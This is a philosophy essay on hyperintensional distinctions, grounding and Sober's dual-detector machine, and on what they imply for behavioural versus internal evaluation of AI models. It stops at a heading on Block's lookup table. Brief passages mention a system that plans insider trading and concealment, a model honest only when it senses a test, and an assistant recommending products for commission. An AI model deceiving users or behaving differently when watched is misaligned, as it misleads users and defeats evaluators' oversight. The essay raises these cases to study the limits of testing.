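# Same Outputs, Different Grounds: Hyperintensional Distinctions and the Behavioural Evaluation of AI Systems

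## What it means for equal outputs to have different grounds

Behavioural evaluation judges an AI system by what it does. An evaluator gives the system inputs, such as questions or tasks, and scores the outputs. Two systems can earn the same score, and can even agree on every question anyone could ask them, while quite different things inside them account for their answers. Whether testing outputs could ever reveal such a difference is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one. The philosophical part belongs to the study of hyperintensional distinctions, which are distinctions between things that coincide in every possible case.

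Suppose two pupils, Ruth and Ivan, are learning to square whole numbers. When the teacher asks for the square of 7, Ruth multiplies 7 by 7, while Ivan adds up the first seven odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13. Both write 49. The first n odd numbers always add up to n², so as long as neither pupil makes a mistake, a teacher who sees only their final answers can't tell them apart by asking for the square of any whole number. Their methods still differ, and the difference can matter. When the class moves on to squaring fractions, Ruth can still multiply, but Ivan's method no longer works because there is no such thing as the first two and a half odd numbers.

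### Extension, intension and hyperintension

The extension of an expression is what it applies to in the actual world. The extension of a name is the thing it names, the extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value. In the textbook example, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension. They still differ in meaning. There could have been an animal with a heart but no kidneys, and only the first phrase would have applied to it.

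Philosophers handle such cases with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. *Is grounding a hyperintensional phenomenon?* (Duncan, Miller and Norton, 2017) defines the intension of an expression as a function from possible worlds to extensions. The intension of a predicate gives, for each world, the things that satisfy the predicate there. The intension of a sentence gives the worlds in which the sentence is true. The two phrases about organs have the same extension but different intensions. An intensional distinction is one that shows up in some possible case, even if it shows up in no actual one.

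Things can differ even when their intensions match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant who is told of either a 40 per cent chance of success or a 60 per cent chance of failure. The two statements are true in exactly the same worlds, yet people are more inclined to believe the outcome will be good when they hear the chance of success. A concept is hyperintensional if it applies differently to necessarily equivalent contents, as belief seems to here. The entry divides such concepts into representational ones, which concern how people think and talk, and "worldly" ones, such as explanation and grounding, which seem to concern the things themselves. Worldly concepts are more directly relevant to what happens inside a machine. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, attribute the appearance of hyperintensionality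 to unreliable habits of judgement.

Transparent Intensional Logic, an approach to meaning pioneered by the logician Pavel Tichý, comes close to the case of Ruth and Ivan. It takes the meaning of an expression to be a structured procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. On that view, "n times n" and "the sum of the first n odd numbers" differ in meaning because the procedures differ, although both yield the same number for every n.

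Two predicates are necessarily coextensive when they are true of the same things in every possible world, as "triangle" and "closed straight-sided figure with three sides" are. Duncan, Miller and Norton warn that writers also use the phrase more loosely, for expressions whose referents exist in the same worlds. Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates presumably exist in the same worlds, but their names have different extensions because one refers to a man and the other to a set.

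### Grounding

Grounding is the non-causal relation, usually expressed by "in virtue of", in which some facts determine or explain another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) begins with the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Striking and picketing are different properties, since drivers can also strike by following every safety rule so carefully that work stalls. The picketing does not cause the strike, which has earlier causes, such as a dispute over pay deductions. Grounding also requires more than a necessary connection, because every fact necessitates that 2 + 2 = 4, but picketing does not explain arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about whether grounding is itself a kind of explanation or a kind of determination that underlies explanations, but either reading works for questions about AI models.

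Facts fully ground another fact when together they completely explain it, and partially ground it when they contribute to the explanation. Picketing only partially grounds the strike, because the explanation also needs the fact that the picketers work for the company. In *Metaphysical Dependence*, Rosen (2010) defines partial ground in terms of full ground. He writes [p] for the fact that p, and [p] ← Γ for the claim that the facts in a collection Γ together ground [p]. Then [q] partially grounds [p] when [q] belongs to some collection Γ such that [p] ← Γ. A few philosophers dispute this definition and offer examples of partial grounds that no further facts would turn into a full ground.

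If the facts in Γ ground [p], adding an arbitrary fact to Γ need not give another ground of [p], because every fact in a ground must help make p the case. A list of everything inside a computer therefore does not yet explain why it gives the output it does, since some of its parts may play no part in producing that output.

Grounding can distinguish between sentences that are necessarily equivalent. The standard example uses Beijing and {Beijing}, the set whose only member is Beijing. On the usual assumptions, the set exists in exactly the worlds where the city does, so "Beijing exists" and "{Beijing} exists" are necessarily equivalent. However, the city's existence grounds the set's existence but not vice versa, so swapping the two sentences turns a true grounding claim into a false one. Because no possible world contains one without the other, the direction of grounding cannot be determined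 from which of them exists in each world.

Rosen has a less artificial example from the philosophy of law. Legal positivists hold that social facts alone, such as the acts of officials, make the law what it is. Their opponents hold that moral facts also help make it what it is. Both sides can agree that any two possible worlds with the same social facts have the same laws, because the opponents may think that the social facts fix the moral ones. They would still disagree about whether moral facts help ground the law. Rosen concedes that philosophers have no explicit method for deciding whether one fact grounds another.

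### Varying grounds and equivalent facts

Two claims about grounding are easy to confuse. The first is that a single kind of fact can have different grounds in different cases. If Fred is in New York, then the fact that he is in New York or Rome obtains in virtue of his being in New York. Had he been in Rome, the same statement would have been true because he was in Rome. Possible cases distinguish these grounds, since Fred is in New York in some worlds and in Rome in others. The second claim, which the Beijing example illustrates, is that two facts can obtain in all the same cases and still differ in what they ground.

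The case of Ruth and Ivan is more like Fred's than like the Beijing example. Both pupils write 49, which is the same kind of fact in each case, but multiplication explains Ruth's answer and addition explains Ivan's. A world in which a pupil multiplies differs from one in which the pupil adds, and anyone who looked at the rough working could tell them apart. Similarly, two AI models with the same outputs and different internals differ in the ordinary sense that they are built differently, and nothing in the metaphysics of grounding makes that difference unobservable.

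The rules "multiply n by itself" and "add the first n odd numbers" give the same answer for every n. If an examiner can vary only the questions, then the questions correspond to the possible worlds in the case of Beijing and {Beijing}, and the rules differ in a way that no question can reveal. The difficulty goes away once the examiner can look at something besides answers, whereas no further possible case would reverse the order of grounding between the city and its set. An argument that moves straight from "grounding is hyperintensional" to "hidden differences between AI models are undetectable" therefore leaves out a premise, that examiners can observe only answers.

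### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a computation that many simple units carry out together. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, passes along further connections to other units, and the last units give the output. The layout of units and connections is the network's architecture. Training adjusts the weights over many examples. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. The network's input-output function is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that gives its output for each possible input.

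A language model is a network that continues text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model with fixed weights does this. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A selection rule then either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, with the scores setting the odds. The chosen token joins the text, and the cycle repeats.

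Two very small networks can have the same input-output function but differ internally. Both take a number x and return its absolute value, so 3 and −3 both give 3.

- The two-unit network has one unit that passes positive inputs on and turns negative ones into zero, and another that does the same after reversing the sign. The output is the sum of their activations, max(0, x) + max(0, −x).
- The one-unit network has a single unit of the kind that passes positive inputs on. The output is twice its activation minus the original input, which arrives by a direct connection: 2·max(0, x) − x.

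On the input −3, the two-unit network has activations 0 and 3, which sum to 3. The one-unit network has a single activation of 0, and subtracting −3 from it also gives 3. The outputs match for every number, though only the two-unit network has a unit that responds to negative inputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the function two networks share does not determine how each one computes its outputs.

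### Causes, constitution and reasons

People who ask about the internal grounds of a model's outputs may be asking about causes, about constitution or about reasons.

Causes belong to a particular output on a particular occasion. When the two-unit network returns 3 for the input −3, the causes include the activation of its sign-reversing unit, whereas for the input 3 they include the activation of the other unit instead. The same output from one network can therefore have different causes on different occasions, much as an either-or statement can be true because of either half. In a language model, the causes of a word include the earlier text, the activations that follow from it and, if the selection rule draws at random, the result of that draw.

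Constitution concerns standing facts about the model. The two-unit network has its input-output function in virtue of its architecture and weights, even when nobody is running it. Similarly, the glass in Rosen's example is fragile in virtue of the arrangement of its molecules, whether or not anyone ever drops it. If someone drops it, the fall causes the breakage but is not part of what the glass's fragility consists in. For a language model, a single weight is at most a partial ground of the input-output function. A full constitutive ground has to include the weights, the architecture and the selection rule, since the same scores under a different rule give different odds of each output.

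The word "mechanism" connects causes and constitution. A model's mechanism is the causal organisation inside it that turns inputs into outputs, that is, which parts respond to what and what they then affect. Claims about mechanism are more general than the causal story of a single output. They are also usually coarser than a list of weights, and a tiny change to one weight may leave the organisation unchanged.

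An agent's reasons are the considerations in the light of which they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes these from considerations that merely favour an act and from facts that merely explain it. A finance minister may introduce a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child obesity, while a corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company. An agent's reason can differ from the fact that explains the act. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona in the light of her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so the fact that explains the killing is only that he believes she was unfaithful. An agent can also have two reasons for an act and be moved by only one. Someone might know that vacuuming early will save time and annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but do it purely to save time.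 A list of the reasons available to an agent therefore does not show which of them the agent acted on.

An AI model may not act on reasons at all. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explaining a system by its internal mechanisms from interpreting it in terms of propositional attitudes (states such as beliefs and desires, or generalisations of them). Shkolnikov's coin-flipping system shows why moving from the first to the second requires separate evidence. One coin flip determines whether the system announces that it will trade on insider information, and another determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the result is a plan to trade and conceal. The two flips cause this output, and the system has a definite construction, but nothing in the system selects concealment because of its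 effect on the user, so it has no reason for concealing. To establish that a model misled someone in order to gain by it, an investigator therefore needs more than a misleading output and its causal history.

### Three grades of agreement

Two models can give "the same outputs" on the inputs in a test, on the inputs that come up in use, or on every possible input. They are test-equivalent if they agree on every input in a given test, even if they differ on other inputs. They are behaviour-equivalent if they agree on every possible input, and so have the same input-output function. Agreement in use falls between these, and how many inputs it covers depends on who uses the models and for what.

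Two rules from elementary mathematics show how the grades differ. The doubling rule starts at 1 and doubles at each step. The circle rule gives the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into when straight lines join every pair of n points on its edge. A formula for the circle rule is C(n, 4) + C(n, 2) + 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Input n | Doubling rule | Circle rule |
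|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 31 |

Suppose one model follows the doubling rule and another the circle rule. On a test of the inputs 1 to 5 they are test-equivalent, and the evaluator has no ground for preferring either. If users never ask about more than five points, the models also agree in use, and the choice between them makes no practical difference. They are still not behaviour-equivalent, because their outputs differ at 6 and differ more at 7, where the doubling rule gives 64 and the circle rule 57. The difference between these rules is intensional, and a longer test would reveal it, whereas no input separates Ruth's rule from Ivan's.

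Behaviour-equivalent systems agree in any test and in any use, but test-equivalent systems are guaranteed to agree in use only if the test covers the inputs that users will supply. Evaluators seldom know those inputs in advance, and they cannot test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different prompts of exactly ten tokens, and real prompts are far longer.

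"Every possible input" has no definite meaning until someone says what counts as an input. Ruth and Ivan are behaviour-equivalent over the whole numbers but not over the fractions. If a model draws its words at random, another model is behaviour-equivalent to it only if it gives each output with the same probability for each input. The two may still produce different sentences on any one occasion, so an evaluator has to sample both repeatedly and compare frequencies.

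### What tests observe

A behavioural test is a procedure whose result depends only on the outputs a model gives to chosen inputs. The tester may fix the inputs beforehand or choose each one based on earlier outputs. In an internal test, the tester also reads the weights, records activations while the model runs, or changes some of them and checks what happens to the output. No behavioural test can distinguish the two small networks, however many inputs it uses, and a short proof extends this to every behaviour-equivalent pair. An internal test can distinguish the two small networks with a single recording on the input −3, because only the two-unit network has a unit whose activation is then 3.

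Outside evaluators are mostly limited to behavioural tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs without inspecting its weights, activations or intermediate computations, and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal risks that the final answer does not. But this text is also output, so a test that relies on it is still behavioural, and the written steps may not match the steps that caused the answer.

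At the other end is white-box access, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines to include the training data and training process as well as the weights. The company that owns the model typically has this access. A business that deploys another company's model usually has grey-box access, meaning it holds the logs, the standing instructions to the model and the record of actions the model took through other software, but not the weights. These records are good evidence of which inputs the model has received in use. They contain no activations, and on their own they could not distinguish the two-unit network from the one-unit network.

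## Philosophical argument: two detectors that never disagree

An internal test can show which parts of a system are at work when it gives an output. It may not show which feature of the input the system responds to if two descriptions of that feature fit exactly the same things in every possible case. In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober devised an imaginary machine to show that one such description can be right and the other wrong. He was arguing against a view that Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, calls the modal theory. On this view, properties are identical if and only if they are necessarily coextensive, and facts are identical if and only if they are necessarily equivalent. The theory is simple and posits fewer facts than its rivals do, but it is false if Sober was right.

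### Sober's machine

The machine sorts pieces of wire with two detectors, one after the other. The first, a closed-figure filter, passes a wire only if it forms a closed plane figure with straight sides. The wires that pass go to an angle counter, which lets a straight-sided wire out of the machine only if it has exactly three angles.

Suppose someone feeds in a triangular wire and it comes out at the other end. The wire is a triangle, which here means a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, and also a trilateral, which means one with three sides. Nothing could be a triangle without being a trilateral, or the reverse. Sober nevertheless thought that the wire came out because it was a triangle and not because it was a trilateral, since the machine has a part sensitive to angles but none sensitive to sides. Identical properties cannot differ in what they cause, so if he is right,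 being a triangle and being a trilateral are two properties, and the modal theory fails.

The angle counter and the side counter detect different properties. Marshall points out that the angle counter would pass an open figure with four sides, because it has only three angles. It would also pass three separate wires with one bend each, although they have six straight segments in total.

A quicker argument for Sober's conclusion is that the fact about angles contains angularity as an ingredient and the fact about sides does not. Marshall replies that this assumes facts are built up like sentences. If facts were more like pictures, a single picture of a triangle would show both its three angles and its three sides, and there would be no reason to count two facts. Sober's machine is interesting because it seems to provide causal evidence instead.

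### A sibling for the machine

Imagine a second machine with the same closed-figure filter, followed by a side counter that passes only wires with three straight sides in all. Call Sober's original the angle machine and the second the side machine. The table shows what happens to four wires when someone feeds them into the whole machines, and when someone opens the casing and puts them directly into the counters.

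| Wire | Sides | Angles | Angle machine | Side machine | Angle counter alone | Side counter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed triangle | 3 | 3 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Closed quadrilateral | 4 | 4 | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| Open chain of four segments | 4 | 3 | stops | stops | passes | stops |
| Open chain of three segments | 3 | 2 | stops | stops | stops | passes |

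The whole machines agree on every row, and they would agree on any row we added. In a closed figure, every side has two ends and every corner joins two of those ends, so there are as many corners as sides. An open chain has one fewer corner than segments, because its two loose ends are not joined. The counters can disagree about open chains, but the filter stops every open chain before it reaches them.

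This agreement depends on the wire keeping its shape on the way through. If one corner of a closed quadrilateral opened just after the filter, the wire would reach the counter with four sides and three angles, so the angle machine would pass it and the side machine would stop it. The machines are behaviour-equivalent over wires that enter at the front and stay intact. Anyone who can interfere between the stages can give the machines inputs that an ordinary user cannot, and researchers can interfere with the inner stages of neural networks in a similar way.

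### What kind of difference it is

If someone put an open chain of four segments straight into the second stage, it would come out of the angle machine but not the side machine. This difference depends on how each machine was built, which is a contingent fact. In some possible worlds the workshop contains only the angle machine, and in others it contains only the side machine. The difference is therefore an ordinary modal one, located in the machines' components, and the modal theory can account for it. By the theory's own standard, having three angles and having three sides are different properties, because an open chain can have one without the other.

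The choice between two descriptions of a single machine is hyperintensional. The angle machine can be said to respond to a wire's being a triangle or to its being a trilateral, and any possible wire that is a triangle is also a trilateral, and vice versa. This choice arises for the angle machine on its own, although having a second machine makes it tempting to call one a triangle detector and the other a trilateral detector.

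Networks that behave identically but have different internals likewise form a hyperintensional pair only by analogy, with inputs playing the role of possible worlds. If no possible case could distinguish two models by their behaviour or their internals, they would have the same design in every detail, and only the descriptions of that design could differ.

### Marshall's criticism

Sober's argument depends on when each step happens. Suppose the wire is in the filter at time t1, is in the angle counter at t2, and comes out at t3. Its shape after t3 cannot have caused the output, so the cause must be its shape at t1 or at t2.

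By t2 it no longer matters whether the wire is closed. The angle counter passes anything with three angles, so the relevant fact at t2 is just that the wire has three angles. Adding that it is closed would be like adding that it is blue, since neither fact made a difference at that stage. Because leaving the counter amounts to leaving the machine, Marshall concludes that the wire's being a triangle at t2 did not cause the output.

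At t1 both features matter, but they work by different routes. Because the wire is closed at t1, it gets into the counter. Because it has three angles at t1, it still has three at t2. Being in the counter and having three angles then lead to the output. If causes carry over from each step to the next, as they plausibly do here, two facts about t1 jointly cause the output:

[the wire is closed and straight-sided at t1] together with [the wire has three angles at t1].

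Sober needs a different claim, that the output had a single conjunctive cause, the fact that the wire is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles at t1. Marshall argues that this fact did not cause the output. It does not cause the wire to reach the counter, because the number of angles is irrelevant to that, and it does not cause the wire to keep its three angles, because closedness is irrelevant to that. Any cause of the output must work through one of these two steps, and the conjunctive fact causes neither. Marshall supports this with a principle of causal exclusion. Unless an effect has two independent sufficient causes, as when a match and lightning both set fire to the same house, only one set of facts at a given time completely causes it. If that set includes the two separate facts, the principle rules out their conjunction as a further cause.

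Not everyone accepts the exclusion principle. Some philosophers hold that whenever two facts jointly cause something, their conjunction causes it too. Sober's argument requires that the wire's being a triangle caused the output and that its being a trilateral did not. The rule supports the first claim, but Marshall charges that the argument for the second assumes what it must prove. The joint causes were the wire's being closed and its having three angles, so the rule makes their conjunction a cause. On the modal theory, that conjunction is the same fact as the wire's being closed with three sides, so the rule makes that fact a cause as well. Only someone who already takes the two facts to be distinct can resist this step, but their distinctness is what the argument was supposed to show.

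A counterfactual test of causation does not help either. If the wire had not been a closed figure with three angles, the machine would not have passed it. But the same would be true if the wire had not been a closed figure with three sides, so the test counts both facts as causes.

Sober could get the result he wants from the rule that if a conjunction helps to cause something, its conjuncts jointly help to cause it. Closedness and three-sidedness did not jointly cause the angle machine's output, so by this rule their conjunction did not cause it either. Marshall objects that the rule conflicts with the modal theory even without the machine. On the modal theory, the fact that Suzy throws a rock is identical to the conjunction of that fact with the trivial fact that she either throws a rock or does not. If her throw breaks a window, the rule implies that the trivial fact also helped to cause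 the breakage, which is absurd. An opponent of the modal theory can blame the theory for this and keep the rule. But then the rule refutes the theory without Sober's machine, and Marshall finds no independent reason to accept the rule.

Other shapes lead to the same difficulty. A circle can be defined as a closed plane figure whose points all lie at the same distance from some point, or as one with constant curvature. A machine could measure the curvature at each point and pass the figure if all the readings matched. Many separate facts about points would then jointly cause the output, and it would again be unclear whether the conjunctive fact also caused it. Another machine could sweep a rod of fixed length around inside the figure and pass it if the rod stayed in contact all the way. This machine could be described equally well as measuring curvature or distance. Marshall takes the two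 cases to illustrate a general dilemma. If a machine's detectors measure different aspects of the input, the argument faces the problem of joint causes, and if they measure only one aspect, there is no reason to prefer either description.

### Whether the choice survives

Sober can safely say that closedness and three angles jointly caused the angle machine's output, and that closedness and three sides did not. Marshall thinks that people on both sides should accept at least the second claim, which involves only properties that open chains show to be distinct.

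The choice between "triangle" and "trilateral" as names for what the whole machine responds to is in a worse position. Marshall has shown that the machine gives no independent evidence that these are two properties, though not that they are the same one. Marshall's appeal to causal exclusion is the easier objection to resist, since it has no force for anyone who lets a conjunction count as a cause alongside its parts, whereas the charge of circularity has force whatever one thinks about exclusion. The choice remains a question in metaphysics, but people cannot answer it by examining the machine alone. They also need a rule for inferring what the whole machine is sensitive to from what its parts are sensitive to. Sober's rule is that a machine is not sensitive to a combination of two properties if its second device is insensitive to the one assigned to it. A believer in the modal theory will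 reject that rule from the start.

### Fine's case for distinctions in reality

Defending Sober's conclusion requires other grounds for thinking that reality itself contains hyperintensional distinctions. The best-known argument comes from Kit Fine's 1994 paper *Essence and Modality*, which Williamson presents and criticises in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions* (2025). Necessarily, Socrates is Socrates if and only if he belongs to {Socrates}, the set whose only member is Socrates. On Fine's view, being Socrates is essential to Socrates but belonging to this set is not, because nothing in the nature of a person requires that any sets exist. Having Socrates as its member is, however, essential to the set. If Fine is right, necessarily equivalent properties can differ in whether they are essential to a thing, and that difference does not depend on how we describe the thing.

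Philosophers who accept this kind of example believe in worldly hyperintensionality, while those who trace every such distinction to words or concepts believe only in the representational kind. Lenta (2023), in *Sources of hyperintensionality*, defends the worldly kind against Darragh Byrne and Naomi Thompson, who argued in 2019 that hyperintensionality always derives from features of representations. They compared it to the difference between two ways of thinking of one object, such as "10" and "the number of my fingers". Lenta replies that the number 10 is necessarily even, and that it would be odd to say it has this feature because of how people represent it. It seems just as odd to say that the existence of {Socrates} depends on that of Socrates because people represent sets in a certain way. Lenta adds that someone can have a perfect command of set theory, know very well who Socrates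 was, and still draw the distinction, so it is hard to see what limitation of thought could be responsible for it.

### Williamson's case that the distinctions belong to representations

Williamson's paper suggests what that limitation might be. In ordinary arithmetic, "9 − 1" is another term for the number 8, and replacing one term for a number with another term for the same number cannot turn a truth into a falsehood. So if it is essential to 8 that it is 8, it is also essential to 8 that it is 9 − 1. Even people who can subtract perfectly make the mistake of denying this, because they often picture the natural numbers as built up from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. On that picture, it seems essential to 8 that it is 7 + 1 but not that it is 9 − 1, since 9 comes later and has no bearing on what 8 is.

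Williamson's explanation is that people use a rule of thumb to judge whether something is essential to a thing. They ask whether the statement would be a good answer to the question of what the thing is, and they reject it if it mentions anything that looks irrelevant. This check is quick and usually helpful, but it depends on the wording. It leads people to reject "9 − 1" because of the "9", and it would lead them to reject the claim that Socrates essentially belongs to {Socrates} because it mentions the set, whether or not the claim was true.

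The word "because" triggers a similar check. It sounds right to say that a square with 17-metre sides has an area of 289 square metres because 17² = 289, but wrong to say that it has this area because 17² = 17². Yet "17²" and "289" refer to the same number, so on Williamson's account the two statements are either both true or both false. The first is more helpful to a pupil, and on his account people mistake this difference in helpfulness for a difference in truth.

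Williamson concludes that hyperintensional metaphysics suffers from overfitting. In statistics, a model overfits when it has so many adjustable parts that it matches every data point, including the erroneous ones. Philosophers run the same risk when they trust every judgement about what is essential to what and add distinctions until their theory agrees with all of them. In the arithmetical case, the logic of identity shows that the judgement is false. Williamson has no such proof that Fine is wrong about Socrates and the set, and does not claim one, but he suspects that the same faulty check is at work.

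That suspicion also applies to Sober's machine. It is easy to judge that being a trilateral did not cause the output, and the obvious reason is that no part of the machine measures what the word "sides" refers to. Someone who only checked for irrelevant words would make the same judgement whether or not being a triangle and being a trilateral were the same property.

### The exchange between them

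Fine (2025), in *Reply to Timothy Williamson*, questions whether terms such as "9 − 1" really mislead people in this way and whether any such error would extend to the Socrates case. People may, for instance, read "9 − 1" as the description "the result of subtracting 1 from 9", in which case their mistake would have nothing to do with sets. Fine also tries to remove the influence of words by considering the object x that is Socrates and the object y that is the set. It still seems essential to y to have x as a member, but not essential to x to belong to y.

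Williamson quotes this passage in *Afterword*, a response to the reply, and is not persuaded by it. He argues that nobody can judge the claims about x and y without keeping in mind that x is Socrates and y is the set, and then the check for relevance works as before. This answer is fair, but it makes his diagnosis hard to test by the methods philosophers normally use, because if no rewording can switch the check off, no rewording can show that the check is responsible for the errors. Williamson grants that the explanation of such errors is largely a matter for psychology and, for now, a conjecture.

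*A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (Fine and Williamson, 2026) records in full a debate the two men held in Oxford in March 2026. Fine began by granting, for the sake of argument, that facts which necessarily obtain together are identical. He argued that a language for describing such a world could still be hyperintensional, because different facts can make a single sentence true. "Johnny is having ice cream" and "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" are true in the same worlds, but only the longer one can be true in two ways. That would explain why a parent who says that Johnny may have ice cream has not also permitted chocolate.

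This argument does not rescue Sober. If facts that necessarily obtain together are identical, then the wire's being a triangle and its being a trilateral are one fact, and that fact makes both descriptions true. Sober needs the stronger view that reality itself contains finer distinctions. Fine holds that view too, but set it aside for most of the debate.

Williamson's main example used "furze" and "gorse", two synonyms for the same prickly shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, while "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds absurd. The sentences differ only in which synonym they use, so the contrast cannot come from the plants. Fine agreed that this example should be rejected, because neither explanation seems good once the speaker talks directly about the plant without relying on either name. But he thought that other examples pass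 the same test. For instance, the proposition that it is raining is true because it is raining, and not the other way round, however one refers to the proposition.

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust such examples when they conflict with a simple theory. Williamson puts great weight on simplicity. The possible-worlds framework is consistent and well understood, and it has the same mathematical form as outcome spaces in probability theory and state spaces in physics. Theories that draw very many finer distinctions run into the Russell–Myhill paradox about propositions unless they add complications to avoid it. Fine also values simplicity, but thinks that philosophy is not ready for big theories and makes more progress by working up from particular judgements that seem to have some merit.

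Fine answers the charge of overfitting more directly in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, about Williamson's 2024 book. Fine's own theory, truthmaker semantics, describes what makes each sentence true and separately what makes it false. Williamson sees this separation as an extra degree of freedom. Fine replies that, for simple sentences, a relation of exclusion links what makes them true to what makes them false. A patch's being red exactly excludes its being green, but its being red and round does not, because the roundness is irrelevant. This relation and Williamson's range of possible worlds are both constants, like the speed of light, so neither theorist can adjust them to suit awkward examples.

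The reply is effective against the charge that the theory has an adjustable parameter, but it does less to show that the data are sound. The claim that being red and round does not exactly exclude being green is a judgement about relevance, and Williamson distrusts such judgements. On the other side, the arithmetical example proves only that some confident judgements about essence are false. Neither philosopher has a decisive argument. In the debate they agreed that successful applications would be the best evidence for a hyperintensional framework, and Fine mentioned that people in AI had found truthmaker semantics useful, though he said he knew little about that work. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Worldly Hyperintensionality and the Metaphysics of Explanation*, an abstract on PhilEvents for a conference in Oxford, noted that hyperintensionalists have no canonical framework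 comparable to possible worlds.

### What an evaluator can leave undecided

Suppose a company has two image classifiers built like the two machines. To decide whether a drawing shows a triangle, each first checks that the figure is closed, and then one counts its angles while the other counts its sides. An evaluator can distinguish them by feeding drawings directly to the second stage, but not from the final answers alone. If a developer later removes the first stage, the classifiers will start to disagree about open figures, and anyone who knows the designs can predict which one will accept an open chain of four lines. All of this is consistent with both Fine's and Williamson's positions. The classifiers differ in what they would do in certain possible situations, and possible worlds are well suited to describing such differences.

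Most of the hidden differences that matter for safety are of the same kind, in that the two systems would behave differently in some possible case. A model that gives honest answers and one that does so only when the prompt contains signs of a test may agree on every question an evaluator asks, but some possible prompt would separate them. Similarly, an assistant that recommends a product because it suits the customer and one that recommends it because it earns the company a commission would differ if the most suitable product earned no commission. These distinctions are hard to detect because the tests do not include the cases that would reveal them, or because the evaluator can see only outputs.

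The dispute affects how to read some reports about what a model detects. One researcher might say that a network detects triangles, and another that it detects closed figures with three sides. If Williamson is right, they have attributed the same property to its inputs in different words. An engineer may find one wording more useful, but neither is more correct. If Sober is right, one of the reports may be false. Once the researchers know what each part of the network responds to and how the parts connect, they could decide between the reports only with a rule for inferring what the whole network detects from those facts. No measurement of the network would supply that rule.

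The dispute also affects explanations that use "in virtue of". Grounds exclude irrelevant facts, so adding "2 + 2 = 4" to the grounds of a model's input-output function should spoil the explanation. On the modal theory, adding a necessary truth to a fact yields the same fact, so the objection that arithmetic is irrelevant can apply only to the explanation's wording. An evaluator can usually avoid the problem by asking how the outputs would change if a given part were different. That question has an answer on either view, and it excludes arithmetic because nobody can vary arithmetic.

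A language model might have one internal code for the word "triangle" and another for the phrase "closed figure with three sides", and it might answer a question differently depending on which one it contains. Williamson accepts that expressions can differ in this way, but he objects to projecting those differences onto the things the expressions stand for. Two codes would be evidence about how the model represents shapes, but they would not show that the shapes have two different properties. An ordinary behavioural test could also reveal the difference, since prompts with different wording are different inputs.

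Sober's machine is unusually easy to describe because its filter and counter are separate devices. A trained network may not be divided this way. If it recognised triangles in a single step, it would resemble Marshall's rotating rod, and even a complete record of its activity would give us no reason to say that it responds to angles rather than sides.

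## Thought experiments: whether minds depend on more than outputs

Nobody would say that one of the two triangle classifiers understands geometry and the other does not, but people do want to draw this kind of distinction between other pairs. A student who works out the answers to an exam and a student who has memorised a leaked answer sheet may hand in identical papers, and most teachers would say that only the first knows the subject. Further questions would soon expose the second student. Philosophers disagree about what to say when two systems would give the same answer to every possible question.

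### The case for judging by conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He objected that answering the question by studying how people use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

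A machine might produce the right words without thinking or feeling anything. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) recounts Turing's response to this worry. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. Nobody can check another person's inner states that way either. Konigsberg adds that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test in 1985 as a way to get past philosophical disputes. People who can't agree on a definition of thought can still agree on whether an interrogator guessed wrongly.

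Ned Block (1981) rejects the behavioural view, but *Psychologism and Behaviorism* offers another argument for it. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, because keeping up the pretence through any possible conversation would seem to take intelligence. Block also warns against expecting other minds to work like ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, and psychologists then found that their mental machinery was very different from ours, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent.

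In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, make the more practical suggestion that people assess AI systems the way they assess each other. People cannot inspect one another's brains, and they often explain their own actions with plausible stories constructed afterwards. They still manage to trust each other, because they ask for reasons, pose hypothetical questions and notice when an answer contradicts an earlier one. Chater and Myers concede that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable or deceptive, so their argument supports relying on coherent answers in practice but not defining trustworthiness as coherence.

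### Block's lookup table

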